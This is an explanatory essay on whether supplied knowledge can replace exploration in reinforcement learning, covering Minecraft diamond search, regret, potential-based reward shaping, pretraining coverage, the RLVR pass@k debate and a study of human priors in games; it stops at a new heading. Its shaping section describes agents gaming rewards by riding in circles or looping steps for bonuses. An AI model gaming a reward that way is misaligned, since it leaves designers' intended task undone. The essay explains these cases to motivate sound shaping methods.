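# Can supplied knowledge replace exploration in reinforcement learning, and is the resulting agent reliable?

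## What is exploration, and what would it mean to replace it with knowledge?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trying actions in an environment without being shown the right answer. The agent receives a number called the reward and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Game-playing programs, robots and language models have all learned partly this way.

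Exploration has drawbacks, though, and people often already know what the agent would discover, so they could tell it instead. *A Conceptual Framework for Externally-influenced Agents* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2020) traces this idea to early researchers in the field, who argued that reinforcement learning would need information from outside the environment before it could scale to real-world problems.

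### An agent that looks for diamonds

In the video game Minecraft, players dig and build in a world of cubic blocks, and each new game generates a different world. Suppose an agent starts with no possessions, gets a reward of 1 when it picks up its first diamond, and gets 0 at every other moment. The game is the environment. The state is everything in the game at one moment: each block, each creature, and the agent's position, health and inventory. The actions are what the agent can do, such as walking, digging, placing a block or crafting a tool. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, such as "with an iron pickaxe in hand, dig down; otherwise look for iron".

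The agent sees only the surfaces around it, not the whole state, and the diamonds lie behind stone. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), a book-length overview of the field, treats this as partial observability, where the current view is not enough to act on and a good policy has to use the history of what the agent has seen and done.

The reward also comes at the end of a long chain of steps. *Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep?* (Nottingham, Ammanabrolu and colleagues, 2023) lists the first ones: collect logs, turn them into planks and sticks, build a crafting table, make a wooden pickaxe, dig cobblestone with it, and make a stone pickaxe. The agent then needs iron, because diamond ore requires a pickaxe of iron or better, according to Beebom's *Minecraft Ore Distribution Guide*.

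To give the early steps credit for a reward that arrives much later, reinforcement learning uses the notion of value. The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there on under its policy, with each step of delay shrinking a reward by a factor γ slightly below 1:

V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

With γ = 0.999, the present state has a value of about 0.90 if the agent is certain to reach a diamond in 100 steps, and about 0.37 if the diamond is 1,000 steps away. The action value Q(s, a) is the same sum for an agent that takes action a now and follows its policy afterwards. An agent that had the correct action values for the best possible policy would have nothing left to learn about how to act, because it could always choose the action with the highest value.

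### Why the agent has to explore

A new agent has no such numbers and must estimate them from its experience, which depends on the actions it takes. Exploration means taking actions to learn about the environment, even though this takes time, reduces reward or adds risk. Exploitation means taking the action that looks best on current estimates.

The multi-armed bandit, named after a row of slot machines, is the simplest version of this conflict. The agent chooses repeatedly from a fixed set of options, each with an unknown average payout. Suppose a mining agent can visit cave A, which yields 0.5 per visit on average, or cave B, which yields 0.8, but its first trip to B yields nothing. A greedy agent, which always picks the option with the highest estimate, will then return to A forever and never collect the observations that would correct its estimate of B. It loses 0.3 per visit on average,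 or about 300 over a thousand visits. This loss is called regret, the reward an agent forgoes while learning compared with always acting optimally.

The crudest fix is to pick an option at random some small fraction of the time. At 10 per cent, the agent will eventually discover that B is better, but it will keep wasting one visit in twenty on A, which adds 15 to its regret every thousand visits. Better methods explore the options the agent knows least about. Murphy describes one that adds to each estimate a bonus proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of times the agent has tried that option, so the agent favours options it has rarely tried. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) explains that methods of this kind can keep regret over T rounds with K options to about √(KT), so total regret keeps rising but the average per round shrinks towards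 zero.

Finding diamonds is much harder than choosing between caves because the reward is sparse: almost every action in almost every state earns 0. Until the agent gets its first diamond, the reward doesn't distinguish good digging from bad. Morere, Francis and colleagues (2020) write in *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistically Complete Exploration* that agents in this position can do no better than explore in all directions until they find a reward. The number of possible action sequences multiplies with each step, so the agent is very unlikely to complete a long chain of correct actions by luck.

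Sample efficiency describes how little experience an agent needs to reach a good policy. Agents that learn from scratch with neural networks tend to have poor sample efficiency. The survey *Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that they usually need millions of interactions, even for relatively simple problems, and identifies exploration as a bottleneck.

How much mistakes during learning matter depends on who or what they harm. The machine learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) discusses regret alongside PAC error, which ignores everything that happened during learning and measures only how far the resulting policy falls short of the best one. PAC error is a sensible measure for an agent in a simulator, where falling into lava a thousand times only uses computing time, but a bad one for a delivery robot, which can do real damage while it learns.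 Even regret counts that damage only if someone has included it in the reward.

An agent may not know how its world works (does a stone pickaxe break diamond ore?) or what its world currently contains (is there ore behind this wall?). Murphy distinguishes these as uncertainty about the model and uncertainty about the state, and connects the exploration–exploitation tradeoff with the model. But an agent that digs a tunnel to see whether there is ore at the end is also acting in order to learn. To ask what knowledge can replace, it is more useful to define "exploration" broadly enough to cover both.

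### What the agent can be given

Supplied knowledge is information about the task that the agent did not gain by acting in this environment. Bignold and colleagues illustrate the distinction with poisonous berries. Someone who eats the berries, falls ill and concludes that they are poisonous has learned from the environment, while someone warned by a friend gets the same information from outside, without falling ill. Experience from other environments also counts as supplied, so an agent that trained in a thousand earlier Minecraft worlds brings supplied knowledge into the next one.

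Such knowledge differs in content, and the differences decide which part of the agent's ignorance it can remove.

| Content | Example in the diamond task | What it informs |
|---|---|---|
| General fact | Diamond ore forms only in the lowest layers | Where ore is likely to be, in any world |
| Local fact | There is diamond ore at these coordinates | What this world contains |
| Rule or recipe | Three iron ingots and two sticks make an iron pickaxe | What an action will do |
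| Estimate of an action's worth | With an iron pickaxe, digging down beats wandering | The action values |
| Example of behaviour | A recording of a person finding diamonds | The policy |

Rules and recipes are also general facts, but they describe the effects of actions rather than the layout of the world, and an agent can plan with them. *RLang* (Rodriguez-Sanchez, Spiegel and colleagues, 2022) introduces a small formal language based on a similar classification. A user can write a crafting effect, a partial policy, a goal, or a ban on stepping into lava, and the software attaches each statement to the matching part of the decision problem.

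The main distinction is between general and local facts. A general fact is true of every instance of an environment. In Minecraft, for example, diamond ore occurs between heights −64 and 16 on the vertical (Y) axis and is most common around −59, according to Beebom. A local fact is true of one instance, such as the coordinates of a single block of ore in one world. An agent that knows only the height range still has to search a whole layer of rock in each new world. Knowing the coordinates would let it skip the search, but only in the world they came from.

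However, "every instance" needs a boundary, such as the version of the game. Before Minecraft's Caves & Cliffs update, the best heights to dig for diamonds were between 5 and 12, according to Dot Esports' *Best Y Level to find Diamonds in Minecraft 1.19+*. That was a general fact, but only about older versions of the game.

The same content can reach the agent through different channels. The most obvious is text, in a manual or in a language model's prompt, but someone or something has to interpret it. In a robot-soccer experiment that Bignold and colleagues describe, a person had to turn the advice "if you are not near the ball, move closer" into code before the agent could use it.

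A designer can also put knowledge into the reward. Bignold and colleagues give the example of a simulated bicycle whose designers added a small reward for riding towards the goal. This channel has a well-known trap: an agent that earns a bonus for touching the ball may learn to touch it over and over and forget about the match. Murphy explains the standard protection. The designer assigns each state a number Φ(s), a guess at how promising it is, and pays the agent only for changes in it:

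F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s′ is the state that follows s. Leave the discount aside and the reason this works is easy to see. Whatever the agent gains by moving to a more promising state, it pays back on returning, so going round in circles earns nothing.

Alternatively, the designer can skip the bonus and write the guesses into the agent's initial values, starting with V(s) = Φ(s) instead of zero. For an agent that stores its values in a table, the two methods are equivalent, so the same knowledge can be supplied in either way. Both methods set the agent's prior, meaning the assumptions and tendencies it has before any experience of the environment.

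Pretraining sets the prior on a much larger scale. Nottingham and colleagues start from a network already trained on video of Minecraft play and get crafting recipes from a language model. Knowledge in a network's weights is harder to inspect than a manual, because nobody can simply read off which recipes the weights contain or which of them are wrong.

People overlook tools as a channel for supplied knowledge. Many Minecraft agents collect materials by calling a ready-made command such as mineBlock. Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *EviCraft* that the code behind this command searches the part of the world that the game has loaded into memory, without checking whether the agent could see the block, and then walks to it. Although nobody told the agent where the block was, the system as a whole acts on a local fact that it never discovered. Their criterion for detecting this applies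 to two worlds that have so far given the agent exactly the same evidence. If the agent and its tools choose differently in the two, beyond what chance explains, some knowledge has come in by another route.

### The argument for substitution

With these terms, the case for telling rather than exploring fits into three premises and a conclusion.

1. Exploration is costly, in steps, in lost reward or in damage.
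2. Some of what an agent would find out by exploring, somebody already knows.
3. An agent that has a piece of information can skip the actions whose only purpose was to obtain it.
4. So supplied knowledge can take the place of that part of exploration and save its cost.

The second premise is hard to dispute as it stands. *WordCraft* (Jiang, Luketina and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it clearly with a game in which the player combines 700 items in pairs to make new ones. Only 3,417 of the about 245,000 possible pairs produce anything, or roughly one in seventy. A player who knows that water and earth make mud can do better than trying every pair.

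The third premise applies to fewer cases than it seems to, because many exploratory actions serve more than one purpose. A tunnel dug to test for diamonds also turns up iron and coal, and an agent that no longer needs the test may still need the iron. The argument also leaves out the money and time needed to supply knowledge. Nottingham and colleagues note that text written for a specific task is expensive to obtain, and an adviser who watches the agent throughout training gives up time.

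The conclusion covers only "that part". To conclude that an agent need not explore at all, we would need a stronger second premise, that somebody knows everything the agent would otherwise have to find out, including local facts, and can pass it on.

Even the modest version relies on conditions that the premises don't state. One is that the knowledge is true in the agent's own world. An agent that followed the old advice about heights 5 to 12 would dig in the wrong place in a current world. Some diamonds still occur there, so occasional finds might keep it from ever noticing the error.

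The knowledge must also be complete enough. An agent told the right depth but not the right tool arrives at −59 with a stone pickaxe, breaks the ore and gets nothing. How complete the knowledge must be depends on how the agent handles the gaps. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues hold that background knowledge "need not be perfect or complete in order to be useful". That is fair for their design, because the software returns "unknown" where the user has written nothing, and the agent is meant to learn the rest by ordinary trial and error. An agent that had stopped exploring could not fill the gaps this way.

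Finally, the agent has to be able to use the knowledge it is given. An agent that sees only the screen can't follow the instruction "Dig at −59" because it has no reading of its height, which human players get by opening a debug display. Some knowledge is also hard to put into words. Jiang and colleagues mention the intuitive physics that robot control requires. Similarly, a sentence about depth won't teach anyone to dig a staircase without falling into lava.

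### Average success and reliability

An agent that relies on supplied knowledge can look excellent for as long as these conditions hold. Reliability, in the sense that matters for such an agent, is how consistently it succeeds across conditions, including those in which its knowledge is wrong or incomplete. An average can hide this completely. Let q be the share of worlds in which some condition fails. Then

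average success = (1 − q) × success when the conditions hold + q × success when one fails

In a hypothetical set of 100 Minecraft worlds, ten have altered rules for where ore forms. A "follower" follows its manual exactly and finds diamonds in all 90 ordinary worlds and none of the altered ones. A "checker" spends some effort testing the manual and succeeds nine times in ten in either kind of world. Both average 90 per cent. If half the worlds had altered rules, the follower's average would drop to 50 per cent, while the checker's would remain 90 per cent.

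*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) draws on aviation and nuclear engineering to divide reliability into consistency (the same result on repeated runs), robustness (stable performance when circumstances change), predictability (confidence that matches actual success) and safety (limited harm when things go wrong). It measures robustness as success under changed conditions divided by success under normal ones, capped at 1. The changes it tests are mild, such as reworded instructions or a tool that times out, but the same ratio can be applied to a world in which the manual is false, where the follower scores 0 and the checker scores 1.

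Their measure of consistency ranks the follower above the checker. For a task on which an agent succeeds with frequency p, consistency is (2p − 1)², which is highest when the agent always succeeds or always fails. The follower scores 1 because it always fails in the altered worlds, while the checker scores 0.64. Repeatable behaviour is therefore not enough for reliability in the wider sense. The robustness ratio can also mislead, because an agent that succeeds one time in ten in every world scores 1. It is safest to report two success rates, one for when all the conditions hold and one for when a condition fails, particularly since the people who deploy an agent seldom know q.

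## How does correct knowledge reduce the exploration an agent needs?

Correct knowledge reduces the exploration an agent needs by leaving it fewer possibilities to try. How much it helps depends on the structure of the task. A hint saves a few dozen steps in some tasks and hundreds of thousands in others.

### One layer in sixty-four

Suppose that ore lies in exactly one of 64 layers of rock, that each layer is equally likely, and that one dig tests one layer. (This simplifies Minecraft, where diamonds occur in many layers.) An agent with no other information needs between 1 and 64 digs, with an average of 32.5. If a manual correctly narrows the possibilities to 8 layers, the average falls to 4.5.

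If the manual is wrong, the agent digs through 8 empty layers and then has to search the other 56, which brings the average to 8 + 28.5 = 36.5. Let q now stand for the probability that the hint is right. The expected number of digs is

4.5q + 36.5(1 − q) = 36.5 − 32q

This is below 32.5 whenever q is above 1/8, which is the chance that eight layers picked at random contain the ore. The hint is therefore worth following if it beats a random pick. A manual that is right half the time cuts the search to 20.5 digs. A manual that is worse than chance can still help if the agent knows how bad it is, because the agent can start with the other 56 layers.

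All of this assumes that the agent searches the other layers when the hinted ones turn out to be empty. An agent that never leaves the hinted layers fails with probability 1 − q. At q = 0.9, it finds no ore in one world in ten, but it averages 4.85 digs per world, against 7.7 for an agent that goes on to search the rest. Comparing only the average number of digs can therefore make it look like the better searcher.

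### Twenty choices in a row

Suppose a lock opens only after 20 correct left-or-right choices in a row and gives no sign of progress until then. There are 2²⁰ possible sequences, so a random try succeeds about once in a million. Each choice the agent knows in advance halves the number of sequences to try. Knowing ten choices leaves 1,024 sequences, and knowing nineteen leaves two.

In the ore search, halving the number of candidate layers from 64 to 32 saves 16 digs. In the lock, knowing the first choice saves about half a million random tries. Long tasks with a single reward at the end are more like the lock, so a few correct instructions can make an infeasible task feasible. Most real tasks are easier than the lock because they have several routes to success and let the agent recover from some mistakes.

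Feedback on each choice also reduces exploration. Suppose the lock clicks after every correct choice. The agent still doesn't know in advance which way to turn, but if it hears no click, it knows the other direction is right. It can therefore solve the choices one at a time, making at most one mistake per position, or 20 in all. Many designers try to build this kind of feedback into the reward.

### Reward shaping

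Adding rewards for progress is called reward shaping, and it easily goes wrong. In the bicycle experiment mentioned earlier (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), the agent received a bonus for riding towards the goal but no penalty for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

Klassen (2016) gives a numerical example of the problem in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Each step has a reward of −1, reaching the goal has a reward of 100, and the designer adds 3 for every step in the right direction. One step forward and one step back then earn (−1 + 3) − 1 = +1, so an agent that repeats this for long enough collects more than the 100 for reaching the goal.

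The potential-based bonus from the previous section, F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), protects against this. If the designer's guess Φ rises by 3 with each step towards the goal, the step back loses an extra 3. The whole loop then loses 2, as it did without any bonus. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that a bonus of this form never changes which policy is best, and that no other form can guarantee this without further assumptions about the environment.

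The proof that the bonus is safe takes only a few lines. Let Q*(s, a) be the action values under the best possible policy. They satisfy the Bellman equation, by which the value of an action equals the immediate reward R plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state:

Q*(s, a) = E[R + γ max Q*(s′, a′)]

Subtract Φ(s) from both sides. Then, inside the brackets, add γΦ(s′) and take it away again:

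Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

The first three terms in the brackets are the original reward plus the bonus F, so this is the Bellman equation of the shaped task. Its solution is Q*(s, a) − Φ(s). Shaping therefore subtracts the same amount, Φ(s), from the value of every action available in state s, so the best action stays the same. Klassen adds that the same identity holds for the values of any policy, so shaping also preserves near-optimal policies.

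The proof doesn't require Φ to be accurate. A potential that encodes a wrong plan can slow learning badly, but it can't change which policy is best. This guarantee holds only if Φ is zero in every state that ends an episode, including when the episode ends only because time has run out (Müller and Kudenko, 2025, *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*). Otherwise the agent keeps a bonus that the final step should have cancelled.

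The ideal potential is Φ = V*, the true value of each state under the best policy. Every optimal action then receives a shaped reward of exactly 0, and every other action receives less. In the lock, if opening it gives a reward of 1 and γ is close to 1, a correct choice receives 0 and a wrong one about −1. As with the click, the agent learns from each choice at once and no longer has to open the lock by accident first.

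Designers don't have V*, since knowing it would mean they had already solved the task, but they can often estimate it. Klassen describes how Ng and colleagues did this for a grid in which each move succeeds 80 per cent of the time and otherwise goes in a random direction. They divided the distance to the goal by 0.8 to estimate the number of steps, and used the negative of that as the potential. For a version in which the agent had to collect numbered flags in order, the potential rose with each flag. In the diamond task, a designer could similarly supply the crafting recipe through the reward instead of through text, using a potential that rises when the agent gets a wooden, a stone and then an iron pickaxe.

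### Initial value estimates

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that shaping is equivalent to adding the guesses to the starting values. The proof compares a learner that starts with values Q₀(s, a) and receives the shaping bonus with one that starts with Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s) and receives no bonus.

Both learners correct their estimates by a fraction of the error, meaning the gap between what they expected and what they now observe. For the learner with the bonus, the error after its first step is

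r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q₀(s′, a′) − Q₀(s, a)

The learner without the bonus has the same error, because its starting values contribute γΦ(s′) for the next state and −Φ(s) for the present one. If the two learners go through the same experience, their errors also match at every later step. Their estimates therefore always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. Any rule that compares actions by the differences between their values, including the greedy rule and its usual randomised variants, will choose in the same way for both learners.

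This equivalence shows a limit of shaping. Φ adds the same amount to the starting value of every action in a state, so it gives the agent no reason to prefer one action over another on its first visit. A state potential can spare the agent a long search for a distant reward, but the agent still has to try the available actions and compare where they lead. Someone who knows which action is right should raise that action's starting value directly.

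Starting values also affect how much an agent explores when it has no knowledge. Wiewiora notes that if they are below the true values, the agent may need time exponential in the size of the task to reach a goal for the first time. In deterministic environments, optimistic starting values reduce this to polynomial time. An agent with low starting values sticks with the first action that does slightly better than expected, because that action then looks better than everything untried. If the values start high, each action the agent tries does worse than expected, so the untried ones look better.

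Thorough exploration of this kind takes a long time in a large world, and correct knowledge can reduce it by lowering the starting values where there is little to find. Suppose an agent already knows of a tunnel worth 0.5, and its manual correctly states that no tunnel above height 16 is worth more than 0.1. If the agent sets the starting values of those tunnels to 0.1, it can ignore them and keep high starting values only for deeper tunnels.

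Müller and Kudenko tested how an agent's starting action values affect its learning when the supplied knowledge is correct. Their agent had to cross a 25-by-25 grid from one corner to the other, and they gave it the ideal potential, Φ = V*. When all action values started at 1 or at −1, the agent had not settled on a good policy after 100,000 training steps. When they started at zero, it learned quickly but took much longer to become stable, because it couldn't tell actions it had never tried from actions it had found to be optimal. Moving the starting values by 0.01 solved this problem. The agent had the ideal potential in all of these runs, so the differences came entirely from how its starting values fitted the bonus.

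Nobody can simply set the starting values in a neural network, so Müller and Kudenko adjust the potential, Φ, to fit them. They add a constant to Φ in every state that doesn't end the episode, which shifts the reward of each ordinary step by a fixed amount. But steps into a final state then carry a large bonus or penalty, so early in training the agent may seek or avoid every ending, including the goal.

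They also show that discounting can make a sound potential misleading. With γ = 0.99 and a current potential of 10, any improvement smaller than about 0.1 produces a negative bonus, so an agent making slow progress is penalized. This doesn't change the best policy, but it steers early exploration in the wrong direction.

### A pretrained policy

Pretraining supplies knowledge as tendencies, and even a slight tendency towards the correct choice at each step greatly reduces the exploration needed for a long task. Suppose a policy has learned from other locks to choose correctly 60 per cent of the time at each of the 20 positions, instead of 50. Its chance of a fully correct sequence is 0.6²⁰, or about one in 27,000, compared with one in a million for random choices. At 90 per cent, the chance is one in eight.

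Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, study this for language models. They treat the model as a policy that receives a prompt x and produces a response y. Their coverage coefficient compares the policy the training is aiming for, π*, with the pretrained one, π_ref:

C = max over x and y of π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)

A low C means good coverage. If π* always gives the one correct response, C is 1 divided by the probability that the pretrained model gives that response. For the three locks above, C is about 1,000,000, 27,000 and 8.

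C is also roughly the number of draws that passive sampling needs. In passive sampling, an algorithm draws responses from its current policy, observes the rewards and adjusts the policy. If the only response with a high reward has probability p, it takes 1/p draws on average to get that response, and until then the rewards provide no information about how to adjust.

Training of this kind usually includes a penalty, with weight β, for drifting away from the pretrained model. The penalty limits how far π* can move, so C cannot exceed exp(R_max/β), where R_max is the largest possible reward. Passive sampling therefore needs at least on the order of C or exp(R_max/β) rewards, whichever is smaller. Foster and colleagues take this bound from earlier work on online DPO, a common training method.

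An algorithm that chooses deliberately what to test can do much better. Suppose the policy depends on d features of a response, and responses with similar features earn similar rewards. The algorithm can then learn about many responses from each well-chosen test. The number of rewards needed by XPO, an existing method, grows only with d²/ε², where ε is the acceptable shortfall from the best policy. This bound doesn't depend on coverage, so a good pretrained model is unnecessary in terms of data. But d has to be small. In the silent lock, the agent learns nothing about other sequences from trying one, so d would be about as large as the number of sequences.

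Coverage matters again once computing time is taken into account. Foster and colleagues prove that an algorithm that can reach responses only by sampling from the model must either request rewards for at least an eighth of all possible responses or draw a number of samples that grows in line with C, up to limits set by β and d. In their proof, the algorithm must find a single good response that the pretrained model almost never produces. It can either search through the policy's settings until one makes the response likely, which takes time exponential in d, or draw from the pretrained model about C times until the response appears.

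They also give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that comes close to both limits. It draws many responses from the pretrained model but requests a reward only when a pair of responses differs in a way that its earlier tests don't cover. It therefore uses extra computing time in place of extra feedback, which makes sense when feedback comes from a human rater or a slow proof checker and samples are easy to generate.

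The results hold for a simplified class of policies, in which training adjusts only a linear function of fixed features, so they don't automatically apply to the full training of a large model. They do show that a good prior shortens the search for the good response by making that response likely. Without such a prior, a sufficiently clever algorithm can still reduce the amount of feedback it needs, but it has to search longer to find the response.

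Foster and colleagues also show that, under further assumptions, exploring step by step can replace coverage of the whole response with coverage of single tokens (the word fragments a model writes one after another). For the lock, this would mean a factor of 2 at each position instead of 2²⁰ for the sequence. But the method requires features that predict future reward from a partial response, and the lock has no such features if it doesn't click when a position is correct.

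### Can training take a language model beyond its starting point?

If the pretrained policy determines what an agent can find, it may also limit what the agent can learn to do. Researchers have debated this since 2025 for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a language model writes a solution to a mathematics or coding problem and a program checks the answer and assigns the reward. Some argue that RLVR only makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already produce before the training, while others argue that it teaches new abilities.

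Most of the evidence uses a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. If a single try succeeds with probability p, then at least one of k tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model with p = 0.01 has a 1 per cent chance of success in one try but a 92 per cent chance of at least one success in 256. Training that raises p to 0.9 greatly improves pass@1 but barely changes pass@256. So a rise in pass@1 alone suggests that the model has become better at selecting solutions it could already produce, while a rise in pass@256 suggests that it can now produce new ones.

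Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition, AIME, the base model solved 23 at least once, including all 19 that the trained model solved. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a small model through 13 stages of training on school-level mathematics. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four numbers to reach a target.

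| Study | Stage of training | Solved in 1 try | Solved in 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues, competition-style mathematics | Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| | After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |
| Bangera and Gupta, school mathematics | First stage | 58.0% | 94.5% |
| | Last stage | 61.3% | 96.9% |
| Zhou and Li, Countdown | Base model | 0.1% | 22.8% |
| | After 50 steps | 5.1% | 59.6% |
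| | After 275 steps | 28.5% | 38.5% |

Only the results of Yue and colleagues show a clear loss of breadth. Bangera and Gupta interpret theirs as evidence that the model already had the knowledge, but it solved 94.5 per cent of the problems at the start, so the test could reveal little new ability. In Countdown, breadth rose sharply and then fell, but ended above its starting level. Part of the early rise came from better formatting, since fewer than 3 per cent of the base model's answers were in a valid form. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) reports similar temporary gains on two mathematics benchmarks, but there the trained model's coverage ended below its initial level.

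One objection to pass@k is that a model with hundreds of tries can reach a correct numerical answer through faulty reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore counted a problem as solved only if the reasoning was also correct. By this measure, a trained model of 32 billion parameters stayed ahead of its base model, most clearly on problems published after the base model's training data ended. Yue and colleagues had already checked for faulty reasoning by reading some of the solutions. Of 25 very hard school-level problems that the base model answered correctly, 24 had at least one sound solution. They also found that base models overtook trained ones at large k in code, where passing every test by luck is close to impossible. Lucky guesses probably account for some of the base models' success at large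 k, but they seem unlikely to account for all of it.

Zhou and Li looked for where in a solution a trained model loses variety. They sorted all valid Countdown solutions by their opening, meaning the first number and the first operation. On its own, the trained model completed solutions from a given opening only 1.8 per cent of the time. When they supplied only the opening, as in "Let me try: 4 *", it succeeded 21.2 per cent of the time. The model could still carry out these solutions but had almost stopped starting them, because training reinforces the openings it already samples most.

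The best evidence that reinforcement learning can produce new abilities comes from experiments that control what the base model has learned. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) pretrained small models on artificial arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 operations, then applied reinforcement learning at various levels of difficulty. A solution counted as correct only if both its steps and its answer were right. On problems within the original range, pass@1 improved but pass@128 did not, as the sceptics would expect. But training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model solved only occasionally, raised pass@128 on harder problems by up to 42 per cent. Training on problems far beyond the model's range didn't work.

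The reason is the same as with the lock. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains that a problem on which every attempt fails gives training nothing to reinforce. An occasional success is enough to start from, and as the model improves, it begins to solve some problems that were previously out of reach. Training can therefore take the model well past its starting point, provided that each stage is within reach of the one before.

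Results conflict on whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, describes an experiment by Yuan and colleagues in which a model had learned two functions, f and g, separately. Reinforcement learning then taught it to compute f(g(x)), which its earlier training had left out. *Select and Improve* (2026) tested chains of small algebra problems and found that reinforcement learning achieved nothing unless the model had first seen worked examples of two-part chains, although it could solve each part alone. After the model had seen those examples, reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five parts.

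Qu's own experiments with three small models suggest why both can happen. Models that performed every part reliably still failed to improve when they never sampled a complete solution during training. A modest number of worked examples of combining the parts made complete solutions possible, though rare, and reinforcement learning then produced large gains. On this account, improvement depends on whether the model ever gets the whole chain right, which being able to do the parts makes more likely but does not guarantee.

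Some of the disagreement is also about what counts as new. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RLVR creates new abilities by improving the individual steps of long solutions. This is plausible because gains at each step multiply. If training raises the reliability of each of 20 steps from 60 to 95 per cent, the chance of completing them all rises from one in 27,000 to more than one in three. The base model would almost never solve the problem in 256 tries, so the usual test would count this as a new ability. But it would nearly always succeed given a few hundred thousand tries, so one could also say that training has only made an old solution more likely.

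Neither side has shown a fixed limit. The experiments above mostly use models of between 100 million and 32 billion parameters. Yue and colleagues draw their conclusion about current methods, and much longer training or repeated interaction with an environment might change it. The results agree more closely that reinforcement learning fails when the starting policy almost never produces a success.

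Supplying knowledge directly remedies that. Yue and colleagues found that distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions, raised pass@k well above the base model's at every k they tested. *RL-PLUS* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) mixes outside solutions into reinforcement learning and gives extra weight to correct steps that the model would have been unlikely to take. The resulting models stayed above the base model even at large k, and beat the usual sequence of imitation followed by reinforcement learning by an average of 5.2 points across six mathematics benchmarks.

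A small amount of outside knowledge can be enough. Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a model could apply its arithmetic to problems set in an unfamiliar kind of story. Reinforcement learning failed to produce this transfer when such problems made up none or 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data. It succeeded when they made up 1 per cent, even on problems with 20 operations, although the pretraining examples were all of the simplest kind.

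## How much exploration has correct knowledge saved in experiments?

To measure how much exploration a piece of knowledge saves, researchers have to run the same task with and without it. In the experiments that come closest to this, correct knowledge cut the time or the number of steps by a factor of two to about twelve, and it made some tasks feasible that were hopeless without it. Most of these experiments used Minecraft, but the most carefully controlled one used a simpler game and human players.

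### People without their usual knowledge

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) built a small platform game in which the player must fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and monsters. They did not tell players the goal. They then redrew the game to hide familiar cues, keeping the layout and the shortest route the same. A different group of 120 people played each version.

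| Version of the game | Minutes to finish | Deaths | Game states visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
| Objects look like plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| Dangerous and useful objects swap appearance | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
| As in the fourth row, and no two platforms look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
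| Plain blocks sit among many decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| All of these visual cues are missing | 20 | 40 | about 27,000 |

Without any of the visual cues, players took eleven times as long to finish the game and died twelve times as many times. They moved almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the level. The true effect is probably larger, because many people gave up on this version, even though the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25.

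The most useful knowledge was very general. Dubey and colleagues ranked first the assumption that anything that stands out from the background is worth visiting, followed by the assumption that things that look alike behave alike. Knowing what a key or a ladder is for mattered less. The order of the top two is uncertain, because players took almost equally long whichever one they lacked, and the difference was mainly in how often they died.

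Recognizing the objects also helped players work out what to do first. In the original game, nearly everyone picked up the key before going to the door. When plain blocks replaced the objects, only 42 of 120 did.

The redrawn games might simply have been harder to see, so Dubey and colleagues trained a reinforcement learning agent on a smaller game with similar changes. This agent had no knowledge of keys or ladders to lose, and most of the changes made no significant difference to it. But it needed nearly twice as many steps when similar things no longer looked alike. The researchers attribute this to its convolutional network, which treats a visual pattern the same way wherever it appears on the screen. So even an agent that learns "from scratch" can have a useful assumption built in.

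On a simpler pair of games, people needed about 3,000 actions with the usual pictures and 6,500 without them, while the agent needed about 4 million either way. Even without the visual cues, people needed about 600 times fewer actions than the agent. They still knew about gravity and arrow keys and that games have goals, and they may also learn more from each attempt.

In one game from the same study, knowledge reduced players' reward. The game had a princess and several hidden rewards, and 30 people walked straight to the princess, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward. The players had correctly guessed how to finish the game, but acting on this guess kept them from finding the hidden rewards.

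### Imitating people before exploring

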